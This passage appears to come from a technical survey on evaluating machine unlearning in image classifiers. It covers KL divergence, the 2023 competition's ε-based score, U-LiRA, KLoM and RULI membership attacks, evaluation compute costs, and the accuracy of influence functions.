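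The table also shows why activation distance can't replace accuracy. UNSIR has a smaller distance than random labelling, yet the model it produces still recognises the removed person in more than a third of the photographs. Someone who wants a face recogniser to stop naming them would care more about accuracy.

On a random forget set, RELOAD's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was within 0.30 points of the retrained model's, although the symmetric KL between their outputs was 1.23. The two models got almost the same number of examples right but gave noticeably different outputs. Among the variants tested by Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues, the one with the smallest accuracy gap, 0.56 points, had a KL of 0.395. Another had the lowest KL, 0.380, but an accuracy gap of 1.24 points. Without several seeds or a baseline, the KL difference of 0.015 is too small to show which variant is better.

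The original model correctly labelled one of their forgotten images, a picture of a bird, with a confidence of 0.999. The unlearned and retrained models both labelled it a cat, with confidences of 0.901 and 0.777 respectively. Their labels match, but the KL divergence from the unlearned model to the retrained one is at least 0.05, however the two models divide the remaining probability among the other classes.

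Khan and colleagues find a more systematic conflict across 170 models. Models with lower forget accuracy generally came closer to the retrained model's forget and retain accuracy, but their outputs had a larger Jensen-Shannon divergence from the retrained model's (the rank correlation between forget accuracy and divergence was −0.66). Stronger updates might explain part of this, since they both lower accuracy and change the outputs. Among models with the same learning rate, the relationship held at the middle of three rates but was not significant at the other two.

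### Numerical faults

KL(r‖u) is infinite if the unlearned model gives zero probability to any class that has nonzero probability under the retrained model. Some methods produce zeros deliberately. *Learning with Unlearning* sets its teacher model's scores for deleted classes to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. Its training loss puts the teacher's probabilities first in the KL, where a zero contributes nothing. Putting them second would make the loss infinite.

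Rounding can also create zeros. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is common for large models, a class whose score is 18 below the top score gets a probability of exactly zero. Computing the logarithms directly from the scores, in higher precision, is safer than computing probabilities first and then taking their logarithms. Khan and colleagues compute Jensen-Shannon divergence in double precision and skip any example whose 16-bit probabilities aren't finite numbers. They also count the skipped examples, which matters because a model's most damaged outputs may be among them.

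Another common remedy is to replace very small probabilities with a fixed minimum, which then sets the largest possible penalty. If the retrained model gives a class probability 1 and the unlearned model gives it 0, KL is 18.4 with a minimum of 10⁻⁸ and 27.6 with 10⁻¹². A few such examples can determine the mean, so papers should report the minimum probability they used, along with both the mean and the median KL.

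Another mistake is to treat logits as probabilities. The logits (5, 1, 1, 1) and (7, 3, 3, 3) give identical probabilities after softmax, but the Euclidean distance between them is 4. KL is meaningless for raw logits, which can be negative and don't have to sum to one. Newatia and colleagues describe their measure as symmetric KL "between the logits", though they presumably applied softmax first. The first input to PyTorch's KL function should be log-probabilities, but the function gives no warning if it isn't. A clearly negative result means the inputs were wrong.

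Readers can sometimes check a published value against its possible range. Andreou and colleagues report an activation distance of 1.04 between a fine-tuned and a retrained ResNet-18 on test photographs of the people who were not removed. Both models label more than 97% of these photographs correctly, so they agree on at least 94%. Two lists of probabilities with the same top class are always less than 1 apart, so the overall distance can't exceed about 1.02. The reported value therefore can't come from the formula in the paper.

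In the tables of Newatia and colleagues, all eight methods compared with RELOAD have the same forget-set KL on CIFAR-10 as on SVHN, including the standard deviations. Two of these values also appear in the CIFAR-100 results. This looks like a copying error, so the KL figures aren't a reliable basis for ranking RELOAD against the other methods.

### Which examples to compare the models on

"Distance on the forget set" can refer to distance measured on examples outside the forget set. Andreou and colleagues use test images of the class when they remove a class, and the forgotten images themselves when they remove random examples. Test images can show whether the model's outputs for the class match the retrained model's, but not whether the model still retains information about particular training images.

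Differences can also appear outside the forget set, where a comparison limited to that set would miss them. Khan and colleagues compared the answers of unlearned and retrained models on test questions that neither had trained on. The unlearned models with the lowest forget accuracy agreed least with the retrained model on these questions, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.95 between forget accuracy and agreement.

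Retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones are a particularly useful test, because unlearning is likely to affect them too. For each forgotten image, Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues used the original model's internal features to find the most similar retained image of the same class. After removing duplicates, they had 4,575 images. Accuracy on these was at most 0.44 points below the retrained model's, and for most variants the gap was smaller than on the whole retain set.

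That result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The retrained model classifies every retained image correctly, and the unlearned models classify nearly all of them correctly, but a model could lose much of its confidence on these images without changing any labels, and accuracy would not detect that. The researchers computed KL only on the forget set. Computing it on the similar retained images too would reveal such a loss.

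## Comparing distributions over many training runs

Several retrained models give a baseline for the distance between one unlearned model and one retrained model, but they don't measure the ε in the formal definition of unlearning, which compares how often unlearning and retraining produce a certain kind of model. In the running example, the retrained model gives the correct class of the ordinary picture a probability of 0.90, and model A gives it 0.10. If other retrained models all give it a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, the method behind model A has probably failed on this picture. If their probabilities range from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on the random seed, 0.10 is not unusual. Telling these cases apart takes many retrained models, and also many unlearned ones, because unlearning can give a different result each time.

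A few hundred models are far too few to show how millions of weights are distributed. Researchers therefore record one number for each model on each forget-set example, usually based on the probability of the correct class. Each example then has two lists of numbers, one from the unlearned models and one from the retrained models. The metrics differ in how they compare the two lists.

Like other comparisons of outputs, these lists can show that unlearning failed but can't prove that it worked. Checking one example at a time can also miss patterns across examples. Suppose two forget-set pictures are nearly identical, and each retrained model gets either both right or both wrong, with equal probability. If each unlearned model instead gets exactly one right, at random, checking each picture separately won't reveal the difference, because both kinds of model get each picture right half the time.

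### The 2023 competition score

Triantafillou and colleagues designed the score for the 2023 competition on face images as an estimate of ε for each forgotten example. It works as follows:

1. Train N original models on all the data and N retrained models on the retain set, each with its own random seed. Run the unlearning method on every original model to get N unlearned models.
2. For one forget-set example, take the probability p that each model gives to the correct class and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)).
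3. Try many rules for telling the unlearned models' values from the retrained models' values. A rule with one threshold assigns the values above it to whichever list has the higher median. A rule with two thresholds assigns the values between them to the list with the narrower peak.
4. Work out two error rates for each rule. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that the rule mistakes for retrained ones, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones.
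5. Convert each pair of error rates to an ε and keep the largest.
6. Convert that ε to points, and average the points over the forget set.
7. Multiply the average by two ratios that measure how useful the model still is.

The conversion in step 5 comes from a result about differential privacy. If a method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning, no rule can make both error rates very small, because FPR + e^ε · FNR must be at least 1 − δ, and the same holds with the two rates swapped. Solving for ε gives the smallest value that fits the observed errors:

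ε = the larger of ln((1 − δ − FPR) ÷ FNR) and ln((1 − δ − FNR) ÷ FPR)

points = 2 ÷ 2ⁿ, where n is ε ÷ 0.5, rounded down

Suppose the most successful rule for the ordinary picture misclassifies 10% of the unlearned models as retrained and 20% of the retrained models as unlearned. With δ = 0, the two logarithms are ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50 and ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08, and ε is the larger, 2.08. Dividing by 0.5 and rounding down gives n = 4, so the picture's score is 2 ÷ 2⁴ = 0.125. An ε below 0.5 would give the maximum score of 2. The paper's text numbers the bins from 1, but its formula numbers them from 0. Starting at 1 would halve every score, giving 0.0625 here, without changing any ranking.

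The final score takes account of accuracy on the retain and test sets:

final score = average points × (retain accuracy, unlearned ÷ retrained) × (test accuracy, unlearned ÷ retrained)

A method that keeps 95% of the retrained model's retain accuracy and 90% of its test accuracy loses 14.5% of its points. The ratios can exceed 1, so a method gains points if its models are more accurate than the retrained ones.

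The number of models limits how large a finite ε can be. If a rule separates the two lists perfectly, ε is infinite and the example adds nothing to the score. If only one of the error rates is zero, the organisers discard the rule because they assume that more models would have produced a few errors. With N models of each kind, the largest finite ε is therefore ln(N − 1), which is about 6.2 for 512 models and 6.9 for 1,024.

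Chance can also raise ε, because the search tries many rules and keeps the one that gives the highest ε. Suppose three unlearned models and one retrained model have values above a very high threshold. With δ = 0, this rule gives an ε of ln 3, or 1.10, from only four models, and the example's score is 0.5 points instead of 2. Even a perfect method would probably score below the maximum for this reason. Scoring one batch of retrained models against another would measure the size of this effect.

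Triantafillou and colleagues tested whether the thresholds were overfitted by choosing them on one set of models and measuring the errors on a fresh set. Scores rose somewhat, which is consistent with overfitting, but the ranking of methods stayed the same.

Averaging the points can also hide poor forgetting on part of the forget set. A method that brings half the examples below an ε of 0.5 and leaves the other half completely exposed scores 1. A method that brings every example to between 0.5 and 1 gets the same score, though most people asking for deletion would prefer the second method. The organisers considered reporting the largest ε in the forget set instead, but this would hardly have distinguished the methods, because many were about equally bad on their worst example.

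### What the score found, and the accuracy gap

The contest used N = 512 and computed each score once. To save time, the organisers started all 512 unlearning runs from the same original model. In the later study, Triantafillou and colleagues used N = 1,024 and generally repeated the calculation 20 times with new models to get confidence intervals. Several top entries scored higher than published methods such as SCRUB and SalUn. The entrants had developed their methods against this score, so the researchers also tuned the published methods on it to make the comparison fairer.

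The entry with the best forgetting score, named Sebastian after its author, resets the 99% of weights with the smallest values and then retrains on the retain set. It also lost the most points for reduced accuracy.

The study compared the forgetting score with the accuracy gap, the most common metric in the field. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set left forget-set accuracy at 93.6%, compared with 85.6% for retraining, and had the lowest forgetting score. The paper describes fine-tuning as poor on both metrics but also calls its gap the "lowest", which is hard to reconcile with an eight-point difference. The other methods provide stronger evidence against the accuracy gap, since several had similar gaps but very different forgetting scores.

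Suppose retrained models assign the correct class of a picture a probability anywhere from 0.55 to 0.95, while unlearned models assign it between 0.60 and 0.61. Every model labels the picture correctly, so the accuracy gap is zero. A rule with two thresholds, at 0.60 and 0.61, would still identify every unlearned model and rarely mistake a retrained model for an unlearned one. A single threshold would do much worse. Triantafillou and colleagues found that such narrow peaks do occur.

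Estimates for individual examples also show differences that don't appear in the average. Some faces had an ε close to the observed maximum, about 6, under all twelve methods. Others were hard to forget for only some methods, and the hardest faces differed considerably between the two entries with the best forgetting scores. One of the two left very few faces with an ε above 4, so it might be the better choice where the worst cases matter most.

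### U-LiRA

The competition score measures how well a rule can separate two groups of models. In U-LiRA, which Hayes and colleagues adapted from an earlier membership attack called LiRA (likelihood ratio attack), the attacker guesses about one model at a time. The attacker knows the training and unlearning methods and can run them on similar data to produce *shadow models*. These show how confident a model tends to be about a particular example after forgetting it, and how confident if it never saw the example.

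For each example, the attack fits one normal distribution to the ln(p/(1 − p)) values of shadow models that forgot it, and another to the values of shadow models that never saw it. It then looks up the value v of the model under attack in both:

probability of "forgotten" = f(v) ÷ (f(v) + g(v))

Here f is the height of the "forgotten" curve and g is the height of the "never seen" curve. Suppose the forgotten values have a mean of 0, the unseen values have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. At v = 0.5, the first curve is 2.72 times as high as the second, so the probability of "forgotten" is 2.72 ÷ 3.72, or 73%, and the attacker guesses "forgotten". The same value on a harder picture might be typical of models that never saw it, so one rule for all pictures works less well.

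For the main experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They ran every unlearning method on each network with 40 different forget sets of 200 images from one class, producing 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half of these as shadow models and half as targets. Each image had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it. The networks reached only 73% test accuracy because they were trained on half the usual data without augmentation. They probably memorised more than better-trained networks would, which would make membership easier to detect.

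Before unlearning, U-LiRA and a simple attack that applies one rule to all images both had over 78% accuracy. Unlearning reduced the simple attack's success far more than U-LiRA's. U-LiRA also detected harm that metrics confined to the forget set would miss. After unlearning with NegGrad+, nearly 70% of the retained images became easier to recognise as training data. The figure was over half for SCRUB and for the ℓ1-sparse method, which fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing many weights towards zero. Fine-tuning on retained images probably makes the model memorise them more strongly, which reduces privacy for people who made no deletion request.

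An attack can succeed against an unlearning method on average but fail on some of the models the method produces. U-LiRA gave one image an average probability above 0.9 of being "forgotten" over 100 unlearned models, yet it wrongly classified the image as unseen on ten of them. The models differed only in the order of the training data.

U-LiRA's assumption of normal distributions can also make it less accurate than an attack without that assumption. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case where the forgotten values had two separate peaks but almost the same mean and variance as the unseen values. U-LiRA was about 58% accurate, and replacing its normal curves with kernel density estimates (in effect, smoothed histograms) raised accuracy to nearly 80%. On a real CIFAR-10 image, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. A U-LiRA accuracy near 50% may therefore reflect poorly fitting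 curves instead of good unlearning.

They also tested U-LiRA on PaLM 2, a Google language model, after fine-tuning it on invented personal details, false statements and random strings. The attack's accuracy stayed at about 80% or more throughout unlearning, except on the random strings. Each distribution came from only ten shadow models, so the individual estimates are rough.

### KL divergence of margins

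In U-LiRA's CIFAR-10 test, the attacker always receives an unlearned model and must decide whether that model unlearned a given image or was never trained on it. A random classifier such as model B passes this kind of test because its outputs are the same for both groups of images.

An accuracy check would catch model B, but less severe damage could pass both tests. A method might, for example, lower the model's confidence on all pictures of dogs, forgotten and unseen, without changing any labels. The PaLM 2 experiment doesn't have this weakness, because its "never seen" outputs came from models that had not gone through unlearning.

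Georgiev and colleagues instead compare unlearned models directly with retrained ones. They use the *margin*, a single score for how strongly a classifier favours the correct class over the others. One such score is ln(p/(1 − p)). For an example x, the KL divergence of margins (KLoM) is

KLoM(x) = KL(retrained models' margins on x ‖ unlearned models' margins on x)

KLoM compares how one score varies over many models, so it allows for variation between random seeds. The KL divergence between two models' outputs only compares one model's class probabilities with the other's.

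For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s, the divergence is the squared difference in means divided by 2s². With means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the U-LiRA example, KLoM is 2. A method that always produces model B would have a much higher KLoM on the ordinary picture. Its margin would be −1.10 every time, while the retrained model's is 2.20, so the two distributions would hardly overlap unless retrained models vary enormously. This lack of overlap is how KLoM detects a random classifier that passes U-LiRA.

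Georgiev and colleagues estimate the distributions from 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models. Margins are continuous, so two models almost never have the same value, and estimating the distributions requires grouping or smoothing the values. The result depends somewhat on that choice, and even two batches of retrained models compared with each other would usually not score exactly zero. The comparisons therefore include full retraining, whose score is the best a method can realistically get.

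They compute KLoM for examples in the forget, retain and validation sets, and report both the mean and the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of examples don't exceed. If 10 of 100 forgotten examples have a KLoM of 5 and the rest have 0, the mean is only 0.5, but the 95th percentile is 5. The percentile can also miss high values, because it would be 0 if only four examples had a KLoM of 5.

The probability of any yes-or-no outcome can differ between two distributions by at most √(KL/2). A KLoM of 0.02 therefore means that, for any threshold on that example's margin, the shares of the two kinds of model above it differ by at most 10 percentage points. At a KLoM of 2 or above, the bound is at least 100 percentage points, so it rules out nothing.

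A small KLoM doesn't guarantee a small ε, because ε depends on ratios of probabilities. Suppose 0.1% of retrained models and 3% of unlearned models memorise a photograph. The divergence for this outcome is only 0.03, but one probability is 30 times the other, which makes ε about 3.4 when δ is zero. With 100 models of each kind, an experiment might not detect the difference.

The main tests used ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 networks on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet whose classes each combine several ImageNet classes. The forget sets included random samples and small groups of similar images, such as dogs facing the same way. Gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set and SCRUB often did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged, even though the researchers tuned each method separately for each forget set.

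Training the model to match a retrained model's outputs did much better, with less than 5% of the compute needed for full retraining. Partial retraining needed more than 60% of that compute to do as well on the forget set. The practical version of output matching replaces the retrained model's outputs with estimates called datamodels. It came close to full retraining on both datasets, not counting the one-time compute needed to produce the estimates.

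A method that trains on a retrained model's outputs has an advantage on a metric that compares outputs with those of retrained models. But it also did well on validation images it had not trained on, so its good scores reflect more than success at its training objective. Its largest errors were on the retain set, possibly because the extra training undid some of the original model's overfitting.

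### Separating privacy leakage from efficacy

The random classifier passes one test and fails another because the tests measure different things. Naderloui and colleagues measure both in RULI, their 2025 evaluation framework. *Privacy leakage* is how well someone with only the unlearned model can tell a forgotten example from one the model never saw. *Efficacy* is how closely the unlearned model's output on an example resembles the output of a model that never trained on it. A successful attack counts against the unlearning method on either measure.

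Both tests use likelihood ratios, as U-LiRA does, but with smoothed distributions instead of normal ones. Both compare values from models that unlearned the example with values from models that never trained on it. In the privacy test, the comparison models have unlearned other data, while in the efficacy test they have not unlearned anything. The efficacy test's comparison models may still have trained on other members of the forget set, so they aren't quite the same as models retrained on the retain set.

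RULI also changes which examples the attack targets. Naderloui and colleagues selected 600 CIFAR-10 images that an ordinary membership attack identified easily, mixed them with 600 that were hard to identify, and measured privacy leakage only on the easy ones. They compared this with forgetting random images of one class, as in the U-LiRA experiments, using their own implementation of U-LiRA. The table gives means over ten runs. "Found at 1%" is the share of forgotten images that the attack identifies at a 1% false alarm rate.

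| Unlearning method, targets | Attack | Privacy: accuracy | Privacy: found at 1% | Efficacy: accuracy | Efficacy: found at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB, one class | U-LiRA | 53.75% | 1.13% | – | – |
| SCRUB, one class | RULI | 53.32% | 1.7% | 65.1% | 7.0% |
| SCRUB, vulnerable images | U-LiRA | 62.8% | 8.6% | – | – |
| SCRUB, vulnerable images | RULI | 65.5% | 11.8% | 67.4% | 8.8% |
| ℓ1-sparse, one class | U-LiRA | 50.2% | 0.5% | – | – |
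| ℓ1-sparse, one class | RULI | 51.73% | 1.37% | 65.6% | 18.0% |
| ℓ1-sparse, vulnerable images | U-LiRA | 55.7% | 1.6% | – | – |
| ℓ1-sparse, vulnerable images | RULI | 54.4% | 1.4% | 81.1% | 23.3% |

The choice of images matters more than the choice of attack. For SCRUB, switching to vulnerable images raises the share that U-LiRA finds from 1.13% to 8.6%, and switching to RULI's test adds about three more percentage points. For the ℓ1-sparse method, U-LiRA does slightly better than RULI on the vulnerable images.

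The ℓ1-sparse results show why one number can't measure both privacy and closeness to retraining. An attacker can hardly tell which images the model forgot, since 1.4% is close to guessing. Yet the efficacy test can tell the model's outputs from those of a model never trained on the images, with 81.1% accuracy. Fairly good privacy on these images might be enough for someone who wants personal data removed, but the result would be poor for a developer who needs the model to behave as if it had never been trained on them.

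On CIFAR-10, the ℓ1-sparse method kept overall retain accuracy at 94.84%, but its accuracy on retained images of the vulnerable kind fell to 45.10%, compared with 96.19% for a retrained model. SCRUB's accuracy on these images was 70.10%. This loss barely changes average retain accuracy because such images are a small part of the retain set.

RULI's results on the accuracy gap are consistent with the competition study's. When the forget set mixed vulnerable and protected images, SCRUB and a method that combines gradient ascent with later fine-tuning had accuracy gaps of 7.5 and 7.75 points. The attack found 8.53% of the vulnerable images after SCRUB and 22.75% after the other method. These figures come from single runs, and SCRUB's average over ten runs in the table is 11.8%, so differences of a few points mean little. Shares measured at a 1% false alarm rate are also noisy because, in experiments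 with 250 unseen images, that rate allows only two or three false alarms.

### What the evaluation costs

Evaluations of this kind require many retraining runs, even though unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. The table gives the approximate number of models in each of the main image experiments.

| Evaluation | Models trained from scratch | Runs of each unlearning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 contest | 513 | 512 |
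| Later study, new models for all 20 repeats | 40,960 | 20,480 |
| U-LiRA on CIFAR-10 | 256 | 10,240 |
| KLoM | 100 retrained, plus the original models | 100 |
| RULI on CIFAR-10 | 90 | 90 |

The contest limited each unlearning run to about a fifth of the time needed for retraining. At that limit, evaluating a single entry could take as much compute as about 600 retrainings. Each further entry would require up to about 100 retrainings' worth, because the same retrained models can be reused for every entry.

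Naderloui and colleagues put the computation RULI needs for 1,200 target images at 36 times that of training one shadow model, compared with about 270 times for U-LiRA. The figure of 36 seems to come from 30 models that each take 1.2 times the computation of an ordinary shadow model. Their experiments used 90 models, which at the same rate would take 108 times the computation, still well below U-LiRA's 270.

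Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that doing this many training runs before every deletion would defeat the purpose of approximate unlearning, so they suggest evaluating a method once and relying on the result. That works only if a method that does well on one dataset and forget set also does well on others, and the evidence for this is mixed. When they tested the competition entries on a dataset of handwritten characters with little or no retuning, only some still beat the published methods. For Fanchuan, a top entry, they found no settings that worked in the range they tried. The RULI results also show that a method can look safe on random images of a class but leak information about vulnerable ones.

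Cheaper versions of the evaluation are therefore valuable, and the competition study tested several on its own data:

- **Reusing the trained models.** Training 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models once, and repeating only the unlearning, takes a twentieth of the training. The scores were similar and the ranking of methods stayed the same.
- **Drawing from a pool.** Each repeat draws 1,024 models of each kind, with replacement, from a pool of 8,192. This needs 40% of the training and approximated the full calculation well. Smaller pools did worse, and adding more repeats without enlarging the pool didn't help.
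- **Measuring errors on fewer models.** With thresholds fixed in advance on 1,024 models of each kind, using fewer models to measure the error rates changed the scores only slightly and kept the ranking.
- **Starting from one original model.** This was the contest's own shortcut and the least reliable of the four. It underestimated Fanchuan's score, perhaps because that method adds no random noise, so runs from a single starting point don't vary as much as retrained models do.

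The evidence is weaker for replacing the whole procedure with a simple membership attack. Hayes and colleagues found similar rankings. Triantafillou and colleagues tried such an attack on the top competition entries, measuring the difference between its accuracy on unlearned models and on retrained ones. This ranked the entries differently from the forgetting score, but even with 500 models of each kind, the confidence intervals were too wide to establish whether the two metrics agree. A simple attack may be enough to distinguish a good method from a bad one, but not to choose between two good ones.

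## Influence functions and other estimates of remaining influence

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if an example were removed from its training data. They use only the original model, so they take far less compute than training hundreds of reference models. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s to find data points with a large effect on a regression, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to machine learning.

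### Deriving the formula

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z for a model with weights θ, and let R(θ) be the average loss over all n training examples. Training looks for the weights θ̂ that minimise R. Koh and Liang give one example z a little extra weight, ε, and work out how far the minimum moves. The new weights, θ(ε), minimise R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

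Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Every example has a weight of 1/n in R, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n:

change in weights ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss on z fastest. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ shortens the step in directions that would raise the loss on many other examples, and lengthens it in directions where little other data constrains the model. The gradient for a forget set of several examples is the sum of their individual gradients.

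The chain rule then gives the effect on the loss of any example t:

change in loss on t ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

When t and z are the same example, the product of the two gradients and H⁻¹ is the example's *self-influence*. If R curves upwards in every direction, self-influence is never negative, so the formula never predicts that removing an example will lower the loss on it.

The derivation assumes that R is smooth, that it has a single minimum with upward curvature in every direction, and that training reached it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, but deep networks generally don't. The Hessian is also very large for deep networks. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has over 100 trillion entries. Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹ times the gradient they need by repeatedly computing the product of the Hessian and a vector,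 without ever building the Hessian itself. Each product takes about as long to compute as a gradient.

### Removing one number from an average

Suppose a model consists of one number, θ, fitted to the data points 1, 2, 3 and 10 with a loss of ½(θ − x)² on each point x. The best fit is the mean, 4. Removing the 10 should move θ to 2.

At θ = 4, the gradient of the loss on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative of the average loss is 1, so H⁻¹ is also 1. The influence formula predicts a change of ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, which gives a fit of 2.5.

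A *Newton step* on the retained data does better. It divides the gradient of the average loss on 1, 2 and 3 by the second derivative of that loss, and subtracts the result from the current fit. The gradient is (3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2 and the second derivative is 1, so the new fit is 4 − 2 = 2. The step is exact because the loss is quadratic.

| Calculation | Fit | Loss on the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 4 | 18 |
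| First-order influence on the loss | – | 27 |
| Influence formula for the fit, then the exact loss | 2.5 | 28.1 |
| Newton step on the retained data | 2 | 32 |
| **Refitting without the 10** | **2** | **32** |

First-order influence predicts that the loss will rise by ¼ × (−6)² = 9, to 27, but it rises by 14, to 32. The prediction is too low for two reasons. The formula moves the fit too little, because it uses the curvature of all four data points when only three remain. It also treats the loss as a straight line, although the loss gets steeper as the fit moves away from 10.

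The first error is negligible for one image out of 50,000. It grows with the forget set. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, derive the version for retained data, in which the step is

change in weights ≈ (ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)) × H⁻¹ × average gradient on the forget set

where ρ is the forgotten share of the data and H is the Hessian on the retain set. If the two Hessians are equal, the ordinary formula moves the weights 10% too little when a tenth of the data goes, and 25% too little in the example above.

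### Influence as a metric and as a method

There are two ways to turn this into a measurement of forgetting. One is to predict the target, which is the loss an unlearned model should have on an example after its removal. Koh and Liang use self-influence to approximate this loss. An accurate estimate would solve the missing-targets problem without retraining. In the running example, the target would be much lower for the ordinary picture than for the unusual one.

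This is difficult for a formula that uses only the original model. That model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on both pictures, so the gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size 0.01 for both. The difference between the two targets has to come from H⁻¹, which should reflect that many retained pictures support the correct answer on the ordinary picture and few support it on the unusual one.

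Wu and colleagues prove that the average target for a random forget set is the expected loss on new data. Influence functions would add information only for individual examples or for forget sets that aren't random.

The other way is to compute an influence score on the unlearned model and treat it as the remaining influence. In Gao and colleagues' federated tests, an influence estimate did not reliably detect unlearning. *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions* (2022) uses self-influence to guess whether an example was in the training data. Such a test can work even if self-influence is a poor predictor of the effect of retraining, as long as the scores differ between training examples and unseen ones.

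Papers rarely use influence functions to measure forgetting. Nobody seems to have published a count, but the survey by Xue and colleagues sorts verification methods into five groups (fingerprints, privacy analysis, model performance, differential privacy and reproducibility), none of which is influence estimation. Papers much more often use influence functions to unlearn, and the survey describes Hessian-based corrections for this purpose. The unlearning method adds the predicted change to the weights and uses the result as the unlearned model.

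Golatkar and colleagues derive their method from a Newton step on the retained data, but their Hessian approximation was too crude for that step, so for deep networks they only add noise. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, start from the influence formula but drop the Hessian to save computation, which leaves gradient ascent with some corrections. *Learning with Unlearning* uses a related quantity, each weight's average squared gradient, to decide which weights to reset.

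*Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of expansion to argue that gradient ascent matches retraining only under a condition that rarely holds. The conclusion is plausible, but the analysis supports it weakly. It represents gradient ascent as minimizing the total training loss minus the forget-set loss. That difference is the retain-set loss, whose minimum is the retrained model by definition, so any gap between gradient ascent and retraining in this analysis comes from the approximations.

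As with other training objectives, an influence estimate that has guided the update is a poor way to grade the result.

### Accuracy in deep networks

Koh and Liang tested their method on logistic regression with images of handwritten digits, and the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the changes after retraining. They also tested a convolutional network with 2,616 weights that had not finished converging. For its 100 most influential training examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

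Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated this kind of test on larger networks. They removed each of the 40 most influential training examples in turn, trained the model a little further without it, and compared the ranking of the actual effects with the predicted ranking. The table gives the rank correlations for two test images, the one with the highest loss and one with a median loss:

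| Network | MNIST digits, highest loss | MNIST digits, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The networks in the table used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. On a tiny network for classifying iris flowers, where Basu and colleagues could compute the Hessian exactly, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening a network on the same data from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The estimates were also significantly worse for digits ranked much lower by predicted influence than for the most influential ones.

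On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. The supposedly true values were also unreliable. When the researchers trained the model for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68, a change that can easily hide the effect of a single training image. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) say the reason for the fragility is unclear and re-examine how researchers validate the estimates.

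These experiments measured how removing one example changes the loss on a different example. Measuring forgetting requires estimating self-influence, the effect on the removed example itself, which is usually larger and so easier to distinguish from noise. The low correlations are therefore a reason to be cautious about self-influence estimates, but the experiments did not test those estimates directly.

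### What the formula estimates instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain much of the mismatch. They split the difference between an influence estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

1. **Warm start.** The formula describes a small move from the existing weights, while retraining starts from the initial weights and can end at a different minimum.
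2. **Proximity.** A network's Hessian often has no inverse, so researchers add a *damping* term to it. This has the same effect as penalising distance from the original weights.
3. **Non-convergence.** Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Retraining may then change the model simply because it trains for longer.
4. **Linearisation.** The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
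5. **Solver error.** The product with H⁻¹ is itself approximate.

The first three parts accounted for most of the difference in every network they tried. The remaining two were small, so the formula is a good approximation of something, but not of retraining. Bae and colleagues call it the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, it is the set of weights that minimises

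average KL(original output ‖ new output) − (1/n) × loss on the removed example + (λ/2) × squared distance from the original weights

The average is over all training examples, including the removed one, and λ is the amount of damping. The new model should have a higher loss on the removed example but otherwise keep its predictions and weights close to the original model's.

Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three kinds of actual result on MNIST, removing 20 random training examples one at a time. The correlations are for the change in test loss:

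| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Further training from the original model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 examples, a single correlation in the first two columns means little, but the last column clearly differs from them in every row. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions aren't fragile and can still find mislabelled or influential examples. This is less reassuring for unlearning, because the first column is the usual reference and the estimates barely correlate with it.

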